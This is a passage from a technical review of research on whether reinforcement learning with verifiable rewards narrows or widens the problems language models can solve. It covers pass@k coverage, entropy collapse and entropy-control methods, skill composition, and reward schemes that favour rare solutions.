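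BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 and lost no coverage, but on the three larger benchmarks its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, so it mainly prevented losses. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues ran each method only once. Stopping W-RF after five epochs gave a pass@256 within two points of BBG's on every benchmark except AIME.

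### Does much longer training help?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that narrowing is temporary. In their account, RL first reinforces options that the model already uses and that usually work. As those options approach their maximum probability, they gain probability more slowly. A better option that the model rarely tries can then become more likely, and coverage widens.

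According to this derivation, a token's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This is the same feedback loop that favours common solutions over equally good rare ones. It can favour a rare option only if that option gets a higher reward than the common one.

RL with pass-or-fail rewards can teach solutions that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a common first step leads to a right answer 60% of the time and a rare one 90% of the time. While the model almost always uses the common step, its average reward is about 0.6, so the rare step has an advantage of 0.3 and will eventually become the common one. But the rare step's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a step that starts out 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to become common. If the common step already leads to the right answer every time, the rare step has no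 advantage and never becomes common.

Measurements during training mostly show the opposite order, with gains first and losses later. Chen and colleagues' model solved more of the initially unsolved problems at epoch 2 than at epoch 20. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model through 300 steps of DAPO. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 and Minerva briefly rose above the starting level but ended below it. On OlympiadBench, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number no longer solved rose from 22 to 61. These runs may have been too short to reach the second phase that Yao and colleagues predict, but the results don't suggest it was about to begin.

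Running the same recipe for longer can also fail for other reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose competitive programming scores suddenly dropped when its developers extended it. In other runs, progress stalled while the policy's divergence from the reference model jumped. Resetting the reference model and the optimiser's stored state made further progress possible. After such a reset, a KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the original model.

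### Building long solutions from known steps

A solution that needs many steps can be extremely rare even if the model is fairly good at each step. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If RL raises the rate for each step to 70%, the whole solution succeeds 17% of the time, about 70 times as often.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tested this with four invented algebraic systems. In one, a simplified cipher machine, the model adds two sets of three letters, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on problems with a single operation, then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations.

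Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after RL, and the average rate for these newly solved problems was about 60%. Sampling luck cannot explain a change this large, which makes it much stronger evidence of a gain than a single success in 256 attempts. Across the models, success on the long problems also closely followed the product of the success rates on their individual steps.

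It is less clear how rare the solutions were before RL. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. With more attempts, the models would probably have solved some of the five-step problems before RL. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. RL improved steps the model could already do, which let it solve problems it previously couldn't solve in practice. Either way, the result contradicts the claim that training a model on problems it can already solve can't help it solve new ones.

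### Does RL teach a model to combine skills?

Chaining the same operation several times may be easier than combining different skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues reported that RL can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reported a different result for chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five problems substantially improved performance on them if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Without these, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately.

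RL probably failed because a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward. A few worked examples make success common enough for RL to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues' model may have combined skills just often enough to earn rewards from the start, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

The choice of RL problems matters too:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that they usually still failed problems that needed two skills together. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
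- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy rose to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% after RL on single problems, and to 78% compared with 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, whereas training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

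The *Composition-RL* figures show better generalisation, but they don't show that RL discovered rare solutions, because the models trained on single problems already solved at least 40% of the chains.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and they produced tree shapes that had not appeared in training. The models learned balanced trees, which split the work into similar parts, before deep and lopsided ones. So RL on Countdown can add new combinations of steps, although in other Countdown runs, models lost many solutions later in training.

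### Starting from a weaker model

RL seems more likely to widen the coverage of a weak model, which has more to gain. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to checkpoints saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose considerably. When supervised fine-tuning came before RL, the fine-tuning raised pass@32, and RL then lowered it slightly while still raising pass@1.

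The researchers conclude that the narrowing in other studies comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than from RL itself, but the evidence does not support so general a claim. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no separate fine-tuning stage before RL, yet they still solved fewer problems than their base models when both were given enough attempts. Pretraining had probably included many worked solutions, which might have a similar effect to supervised fine-tuning. The 32 attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss, since in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the base model overtook the RL-trained model only with more attempts than that.

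The results also call for caution because the comparison changes both the prompt and the model. The saved copies needed eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models had none. RL on the earliest copies failed with some random seeds, and the reported scores exclude those runs. On harder MATH problems, RL was less effective, and 10 billion extra tokens of mathematical pretraining text increased the gains from RL more than making the model four times larger did. Fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per problem also gave higher pass@32 than RL did, so varied examples provided coverage that the model's own exploration had not.

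### Rare moves in chess

In chess, researchers can measure the probability of each move directly instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and trained them with RL on puzzles with one best move at each turn. A model earned a reward only if it found every move.

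Shen and colleagues found that simple sharpening, which raises every move's probability to the same power and rescales the results, described RL's effect only moderately well. The best-fitting power varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

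These opposing changes help explain why RL steadily raised pass@1 but left pass@16 almost flat in the larger models. In the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, pass@16 rose sharply at first. For larger models, using the same computation for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

The chess results show that RL can promote moves the model did not favour, but 5% is a high threshold for "rare". A move with a 4% probability appears at least once in 48% of sets of 16 samples. The study does not report how many of the promoted moves started with a probability of 0.1% or less, the range where ordinary RL would have trouble finding them.

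### New behaviour and unusual language

RL can also produce text that looks unlike anything the base model would normally write. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that this happens when a task is new to the model. A reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning, so the model's language may change if it has to find new behaviour.

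One study trained three small base models on GSM8K, each five times with RL and five times with supervised fine-tuning. It measured how readable the reasoning was by showing part of it to other models, without the question, and checking how often those models guessed the final answer.

| Base model | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Readability after RL, compared with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
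| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | lower |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | lower |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | about the same |

The accuracy before RL counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer is correct, because the base models often kept going after answering and invented further questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Llama and Gemma models from different RL runs were also worse at reading each other's reasoning than those from different fine-tuning runs, which suggests that each RL run changed the reasoning in a different way. For Qwen, models from different RL runs were better at this than those from different fine-tuning runs.

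This fits an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that the responses of an RL-trained Qwen model still looked like typical base-model text. Perhaps they would have found something different with a model that had to learn more. But Sullivan and Koller did not test whether Llama and Gemma could solve the problems with many attempts. If a base model is right 8% of the time on average, it may easily solve many of the problems within 256 attempts, so the task was difficult for these models but not necessarily new to them. With only three models, the difference could also come from something else about Qwen.

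They prove that limiting drift must also limit reward, but this does not show that high accuracy requires unreadable reasoning. They measure drift as the divergence from a distribution of human text, and this divergence grows without bound as a model becomes certain of a single answer. A model that always gave the right answer in perfect English would therefore count as having drifted very far.

### Frontier models and the mathematical proofs of 2026

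Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Wu and colleagues' count of problems gained and lost used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *Composition-RL* used models of up to 30 billion. The chess, language-drift and pretraining experiments used models of 5 million to 4 billion parameters. Most of the RL runs were also short and used one type of problem. Leading developers now train on a wide range of tasks, and some use more GPU-hours for RL than for pretraining. That gives RL many more chances to find and reinforce rare solutions, but also more time to eliminate others. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* identifies frontier scale as an open question for its findings.

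Frontier models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In 2026, one disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sullivan and Koller attribute such advances mainly to scaling RL. The proofs show that models trained with RL can produce correct solutions that no human had found, so neither narrowing nor a lack of human examples prevents original work.

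These results do not show how much of this ability came from RL, because they include no comparison with the same model before RL. The systems also benefited from pretraining and mid-training, and some from tools, automatic proof checking and very large numbers of attempts. With enough attempts and a reliable checker, a base model might find some of the same proofs.

RL could be essential in practice for long proofs, even if it only makes the model more reliable at steps that were already common in the base model. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the base model has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. It would complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If RL raised the chance to 99.9% per step, the model would succeed 37% of the time.

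A proof also provides little evidence about narrowing, because one success is enough to settle a problem. A system could find a celebrated proof and still have lost the ability to solve other problems that the pre-RL model could solve. To separate these effects, a developer would have to give the pre-RL model the same problems, tools and computing budget, and count the problems each model solves.

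## Does falling entropy limit what further RL can learn?

Losing variety can limit further RL, because a model learns only from differences among its own rollouts. But next-token entropy, which developers often track during training, is a poor measure of this variety. Models with very different entropies have ended up about equally accurate.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers is

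$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

With eight rollouts per problem, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% when the success rate *p* is 0.5, but only 7.7% when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, and 0.8% when *p* is 0.001. The model therefore learns little from problems it has mastered or from those it almost always fails, where it has the most to gain. Even in a mixed group, RL cannot directly reward a strategy that no rollout used.

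### A law linking entropy and accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used RL to train 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. They used no KL penalty or other measure to maintain entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in next-token entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy over 2,400 training steps came in the first 200. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

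For each model, they could fit the relation between the two with a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is accuracy on validation problems, *H* is the average next-token entropy, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of *b* − *a*. If *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.60, accuracy is 35% at an entropy of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 45% at zero, so a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 can gain less than two more percentage points.

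For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three RL algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

A good forecast does not show that falling entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, which could also happen if the model was running out of problems that gave mixed rewards. The ceiling applies to average accuracy, so it does not measure how many problems the model could solve with many attempts. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with different models or with off-policy training data.

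### Why entropy usually falls

Cui and colleagues also derived how one small update changes entropy in a simple softmax model:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

When the options the model already favours also tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Under natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step to the shape of the distribution, the covariance does not include the factor π(*a*) in front of the advantage.

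In the natural-gradient version, suppose a model has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If only the common token leads to a right answer, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is +0.20 and entropy falls. If only the rare token does, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises. RL can therefore increase entropy when a rarer choice turns out to be better than the model's usual one. It usually reduces entropy because the usual choice is more often right, especially on easy problems, where Cui and colleagues measured the highest covariances.

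They then looked for the tokens responsible, scoring each of the *N* tokens in a batch by

$$\text{Cov}(y_i) = \Big(\log \pi(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \pi(y_j)\Big)\Big(A(y_i) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j A(y_j)\Big)$$

At the start of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average token score was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. This suggested that limiting updates on these few tokens might keep entropy up.

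### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues built two methods on this idea. Clip-Cov picks about 0.02% of tokens at random from those with high scores and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update (0.2% or 0.02%, depending on the model) but penalises changes to their probabilities. It measures those changes against the policy that generated the rollouts, not the model from before RL.

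They compared both with ordinary GRPO and with Clip-Higher, which loosens GRPO's clipping rule. Under the usual 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 stops getting a boost once it reaches 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain more probability.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
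| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% | 21.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8% | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% | 32.3% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% | 36.8% |

These are plain averages of the published benchmark scores, and they differ from Cui and colleagues' averages by up to 1.3 points. Both new methods did better than GRPO, particularly with the larger model. On AIME 2024, however, the simple change to the clipping limit achieved most of the gain.

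Keeping entropy high did not by itself improve performance in experiments by Cui and colleagues. When they added a direct reward for entropy, small rewards had almost no effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate one kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other runs. An ordinary KL penalty also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy. Among runs using their own methods, Cui and colleagues found no relationship between entropy level and performance.

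### Does the law hold up?

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem at temperature 1. Each run made four updates per batch of rollouts unless otherwise stated.

| Training | Final next-token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
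| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy bonus aimed at the starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |

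GRPO and Clip-Cov had the same pass@1, although Clip-Cov's entropy was more than ten times higher. The run with the entropy bonus kept improving on AIME 2024 and overtook the run without one, while its entropy fluctuated around the level before training. This shows that a model can improve without using up its entropy. It does not refute Cui and colleagues' law, which covers only runs without entropy controls, but it means the ceiling is not a fixed property of the model and its data.

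Entropy was more clearly related to pass@64. On MATH500, pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8% under GRPO but was 95.8% under Clip-Cov. On Minerva, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5% under GRPO but rose to 62.5% under Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov therefore seems to have prevented a loss of coverage on both benchmarks. But the highest-entropy run did not have the highest pass@64, and each result comes from a single run.

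The link between entropy and accuracy also varied by task. During training on mathematics, lower entropy went with higher pass@1 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench (rank correlation −0.89). On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the correlation was +0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Jin and colleagues then tested the covariance formula directly. Across five training set-ups, its correlation with the actual change in entropy at each step was generally weak. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while language-model training typically uses AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Cui and colleagues relied on the two curves looking alike over a whole run. Two curves that start high and then flatten can look alike even if their step-to-step changes are unrelated, so the formula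 may describe the general trend without explaining individual steps.

Choosing tokens by covariance may not be essential either. Jin and colleagues dropped the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Pass@1 was almost the same as with Clip-Cov, at 44.9%, but pass@64 was lower at 73.1% and entropy fell to 0.058.

Ordinary training settings also affect entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, reusing each batch of rollouts for four updates instead of one raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@64 by 3.1. Training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 raised pass@1 slightly, to 45.1%, but lowered pass@64 from 74.4% to 69.6%.

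### Entropy can rise for bad reasons

Entropy behaves differently when a model learns to act as an agent, using tools or taking actions over many turns. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text game and on purchases from a simulated online shop. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly shot up and subsided.

The first fall came as the models learned the required format for their actions. Li and colleagues explain the later rises by the similarity between successful and failed rollouts. When two rollouts have similar internal representations, an update that makes the failed one less likely also tends to make the successful one less likely. For a group of *G* rollouts, the average log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

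$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} g_i \cdot g_j$$

where *g_j* is the gradient of rollout *j*'s log-probability. If a success has an advantage of +1 and a *c* of 2, while a failure has −1 and 3, the sum is −1 and the group as a whole becomes less likely. Probability then spreads to other responses and entropy rises. The new rollouts are less alike, so they interfere less with one another, and training can concentrate on successful ones again until they become too similar.

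The extra entropy mostly did not produce useful new strategies. When entropy rose, the models repeated sentences more often and chose product features that did not appear on the shop's page. If such a response still completed the task, RL rewarded it, so some of these behaviors lasted after entropy had fallen.

Li and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, trains the model to keep the representations of successful and failed rollouts apart. It improved average success on both tasks in all eight combinations of model and RL algorithm. The largest gain was for Llama 3.2 1B in the online shop, where success collapsed to 0% with GRPO alone but reached 79.7% with GRPO and SEAL. These results fit the explanation, but the extra training signal could also have helped in other ways.

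Entropy can also rise outside agent training. In Jin and colleagues' Clip-Higher run on mathematics, it rose from 0.37 before training to 0.54 at the end. The run's pass@1 was a point below that of GRPO, whose entropy ended at 0.018.

### Useful variety and random tokens

Average next-token entropy can be a poor measure of how much a model varies its method. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two methods at one token of a 1,000-token response and makes no other random choice. Its average is 0.001 bits. A model that uses only one method could average 100 times as much just by varying its wording.

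*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports cases of low entropy without collapse and of collapse despite an entropy control. With GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. When a model of the same size was trained with the entropy control Clip-Cov, its score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its responses ran up to the length limit and stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups had no differences in reward that could help the model recover.

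*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, similarly describes some low-entropy runs that were improving and a run that kept its entropy while its accuracy rose and fell with no overall trend. It recommends reading entropy together with validation scores.

Counting different answers is more informative than counting different tokens, at least on problems the model has not yet solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) used this measure to compare RL with sampling from the model before RL. If RL draws 16 rollouts per problem in each pass through the training set, it has drawn 160 per problem after ten passes. Song and colleagues drew the same number from the unchanged model and counted how many training problems each approach had solved at least once.

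RL found solutions faster than plain sampling at first but eventually solved fewer problems. Song and colleagues found that RL also produced fewer different answers on unsolved problems. These problems give no reward, so RL would not have changed the model's answers to them if each problem were independent. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on the right answers to solved problems had reduced variety on the others. Nguyen and colleagues' work on interference between problems also suggests this. Some of plain sampling's advantage may come from lucky guesses.

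To counter the loss, Song and colleagues added bonuses based on final answers. Their basic bonus for an answer that the model has already given *N* times to a problem is

$$b = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

This helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test scores, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. A second version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer seen once gets +0.5 and one seen 100 times gets −0.4. A third method, Batch, ignores the history and penalises each answer by the share of the group's rollouts that repeat it. If five of eight rollouts give the same answer, each of the five is repeated by four others, so it loses 4/8, or 0.5, before the bonus is scaled.

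Averaged over three training runs, UCB-Con and Batch beat GRPO on nearly all test measures from pass@1 to pass@32. UCB-Con explored more answers during training, while Batch left the final model with more varied answers. In groups of eight samples, the Batch model gave 5.4 different answers to unsolved problems, compared with 4.8 for GRPO. On solved problems, both gave about 2.3. Neither bonus can distinguish two methods that lead to the same answer, so the bonuses help a model search for a solution but do not directly preserve alternative methods.

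### Starting RL with varied strategies

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tried to add variety before RL began. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to plan several approaches to each programming problem and then write a solution using each one. One method, GROOT, has the model write a tree of decisions and follow different branches. The other adapts verbalized sampling so that the model lists approaches instead of full responses. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions, leaving out the instructions to use a particular approach.

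Given four attempts at each of 1,833 hard training problems, the model solved 155 with GROOT, 42 with ordinary sampling, and 60 with sampling at a temperature of 1.5. Planning different approaches therefore gave the model far more successes to learn from than raising the temperature did.

After this warm-up, Gurung and colleagues trained each model with RL. The table shows average results on hard problems from two coding benchmarks that they had not used in training. Before any warm-up, the model had solved each of these problems at most twice in 64 attempts.

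| Warm-up data | Pass@1, before → after RL | Pass@64, before → after RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2% → 0.8% | 5.2% → 11.4% |
| Ordinary samples | 0.2% → 0.7% | 5.2% → 10.9% |
| GROOT | 1.4% → 2.0% | 15.5% → 18.0% |
| Verbalized sampling | 1.8% → 1.7% | 17.5% → 16.0% |

The models that started with varied strategies were clearly better after RL, but they already had most of that advantage before RL. RL added 6.2 points of pass@64 to the model without a warm-up and only 2.5 to the GROOT model, and it lowered the score of the verbalized-sampling model. The results show that varied training data can widen coverage and that much of the added coverage can survive RL. They are weaker evidence that a varied model learns more from RL.

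The kind of variety in the training examples mattered more than whether they were correct. Gurung and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only incorrect solutions from the two planning methods. Before RL, these models reached a pass@64 of 12.8% and 14.8%. A model fine-tuned on correct solutions, selected from 64 ordinary attempts per problem sampled at a temperature of 1.5, reached 7.9%.

The advantage after RL was smaller on new problems from the same source as the training data, where pass@64 was 39.0% with GROOT, 37.8% with verbalized sampling and 36.6% with ordinary samples. When Gurung and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, all the starting points led to similar scores after RL, though the models with varied strategies reached those scores sooner.

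## Which training methods keep rare solutions?

Several methods keep more rare solutions than ordinary GRPO, often with little or no loss of pass@1. The evidence for preserving different ways of solving the same problem is strongest for replay, which keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier. Methods that optimise pass@k mainly help a model solve more problems. The tests described here used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

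Besides the reward rescaling, entropy controls and weight blending described earlier, researchers have tried scoring attempts as a group, giving rare solutions higher rewards, replaying old solutions, leaving some problems out of training, and penalising mistakes without rewarding successes.

### Optimising pass@k

With pass-or-fail rewards, ordinary RL maximises *p*, the probability of solving a problem in one attempt. A developer can instead maximise pass@k. By the chain rule, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary RL gradient multiplied by *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1), the derivative used in the analysis of overtraining. On any one problem, the two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains that (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) is the chance that the other *k* − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where one more success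 matters.

At *k* = 8, the weight is 7.5 for a problem with a 1% success rate, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. *RSPO* (2025) notes that pass@k training updates the model more strongly than ordinary RL only where the weight exceeds 1, which at *k* = 8 means a success rate below about 26%.

Since *p* is unknown, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates the gradient from the rollouts. If the model generates eight rollouts and *k* is 4, there are 70 possible sets of four. In the version used for the paper's language-model experiments, a correct rollout gets credit only from the sets in which it is the only success. If one rollout succeeds, it gets 35/70, or 0.5. If four succeed, each gets 4/70, or about 0.06, and if six or more succeed, none gets credit.

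They trained models with 16 rollouts per problem and compared *k* = 8 with ordinary RL. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles:

| Test | Pass@1, ordinary RL | Pass@1, *k* = 8 | Pass@16, ordinary RL | Pass@16, *k* = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1, easy puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |

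On mathematics and code, the model's pass@1 was about two points lower than with ordinary RL, but its gain at 16 attempts was larger than that loss. On the puzzles, ordinary RL stalled after solving 12% of the training set, while the *k* = 8 run solved 84%, so even its pass@1 was much higher. When Walder and Karkhanis started with *k* = 8 and switched to *k* = 1 after 1,500 steps, the model kept a gain at every larger *k* with no loss of pass@1. These comparisons stop at 16 attempts and use ordinary RL as the baseline, so they don't show whether the method keeps solutions that the model before RL would find once in several hundred attempts.

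*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also calculates its rewards with a formula, which avoids the computation of drawing many extra rollouts and the noise of picking random subsets.

Pass@1 can fall because the two gradients, which agree on every single problem, can disagree over a whole training set, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves. Suppose the model solves problem A 80% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and an update raises B's success rate by one percentage point but lowers A's by two. Average pass@1 falls by half a point, but average pass@8 rises by almost four points because eight attempts still nearly always solve A.

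### Is pass@k a good objective?

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic of exploration but a poor objective. The formula supports part of this argument. When a model almost never solves a problem, most groups of rollouts contain no success, so the extra weight from pass@k has no signal to multiply. The ARC-AGI-1 results are good evidence against Yu's view, because they show that the extra weight can restart stalled training when the model occasionally succeeds.

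The objection is stronger for rare solutions to problems the model already solves. The pass@k weight depends only on the total success rate, so it boosts the common and the rare solution equally. In the softmax model of a single problem described earlier, pass@k training follows the same path as ordinary RL at a different speed, so the common solution's lead is just as large when the model reaches a given accuracy. The database results fit this. MaxRL, which also favours problems with few successes, kept the base model's pass@128 but used fewer strategies than the replay method.

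### Paying more for unlikely proofs

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a lucky guess cannot hide faulty reasoning. Training the fine-tuned model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO raised its chance of finding a proof within up to about 16 attempts but lowered its chance within 512.

To find out why, they ranked the rollouts for each of 800 training theorems by their probability under the starting model. GRPO often made the most probable correct proofs more likely, but almost never the least probable ones, which are the proofs that matter at large *k*. Raising a success rate of 1 in 512 by a fifth adds about 7 points to pass@512, while the same relative increase for a theorem the model proves half the time has no visible effect.

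Their remedy reduces the reward for probable proofs. In a group of *G* rollouts, a correct proof earns

$$r_i = 1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}$$

where the most probable rollout has the lowest rank. With β = 0.25, the reward runs from about 0.75 for the most probable proof to about 1 for the least probable, and wrong proofs still earn 0. This can reverse the direction of an update. If 28 of 32 rollouts succeed, the average reward is roughly 0.77, so the most probable correct proof scores below average and training makes it less likely. That may be why pass@1 and pass@2 fell slightly.

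The researchers made one pass through 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each:

| Training | Theorems proved at least once |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| GRPO with the rarity reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with the rarity reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The improved runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02. In a separate control, the stronger penalty alone stopped the fall in large-*k* performance but barely raised it above the starting model's. So a large enough KL penalty can protect coverage, and the rarity reward improved it further. In a larger run with the reward, pass@128 on held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

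He et al. attribute the benefit of extra updates to GRPO's clipping rule. The first update pushes common proofs to the clipping limit, so later updates work on rare ones. In ordinary mathematics, however, Jin et al. found that extra updates lowered pass@64. The two experiments differ in task, model and KL penalty, so extra updates are not a dependable remedy.

The ranking is also based on the probability of the exact text. A proof can be improbable because it is long or oddly written, even if its idea is common.

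### Using a judge to identify rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a judge model that groups all eight rollouts for a problem by high-level approach, ignoring differences in wording and algebra. Training then divides each rollout's advantage by *f*^α, where *f* is the size of its group and α is between 0 and 1.

For example, three rollouts might solve a quadratic equation by factoring and one by the quadratic formula, each with an advantage of +1. With α = 1, the advantage of each factoring solution falls to 1/3 and the other stays at 1, so each strategy has a total advantage of 1. Because the division comes after GRPO calculates the advantages, it never turns a reward for a correct answer into a penalty.

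But it also weakens penalties. If the other four rollouts share one mistaken approach, each gets −1/4 instead of −1, so together they receive a smaller penalty than four rollouts with unrelated mistakes.

Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over all values of *k* up to 256. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.302 before RL, 0.273 after ordinary GRPO and 0.335 with their method. The method also scored highest on physics and medical questions. On the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it tied with the starting model. They report no loss of pass@1.

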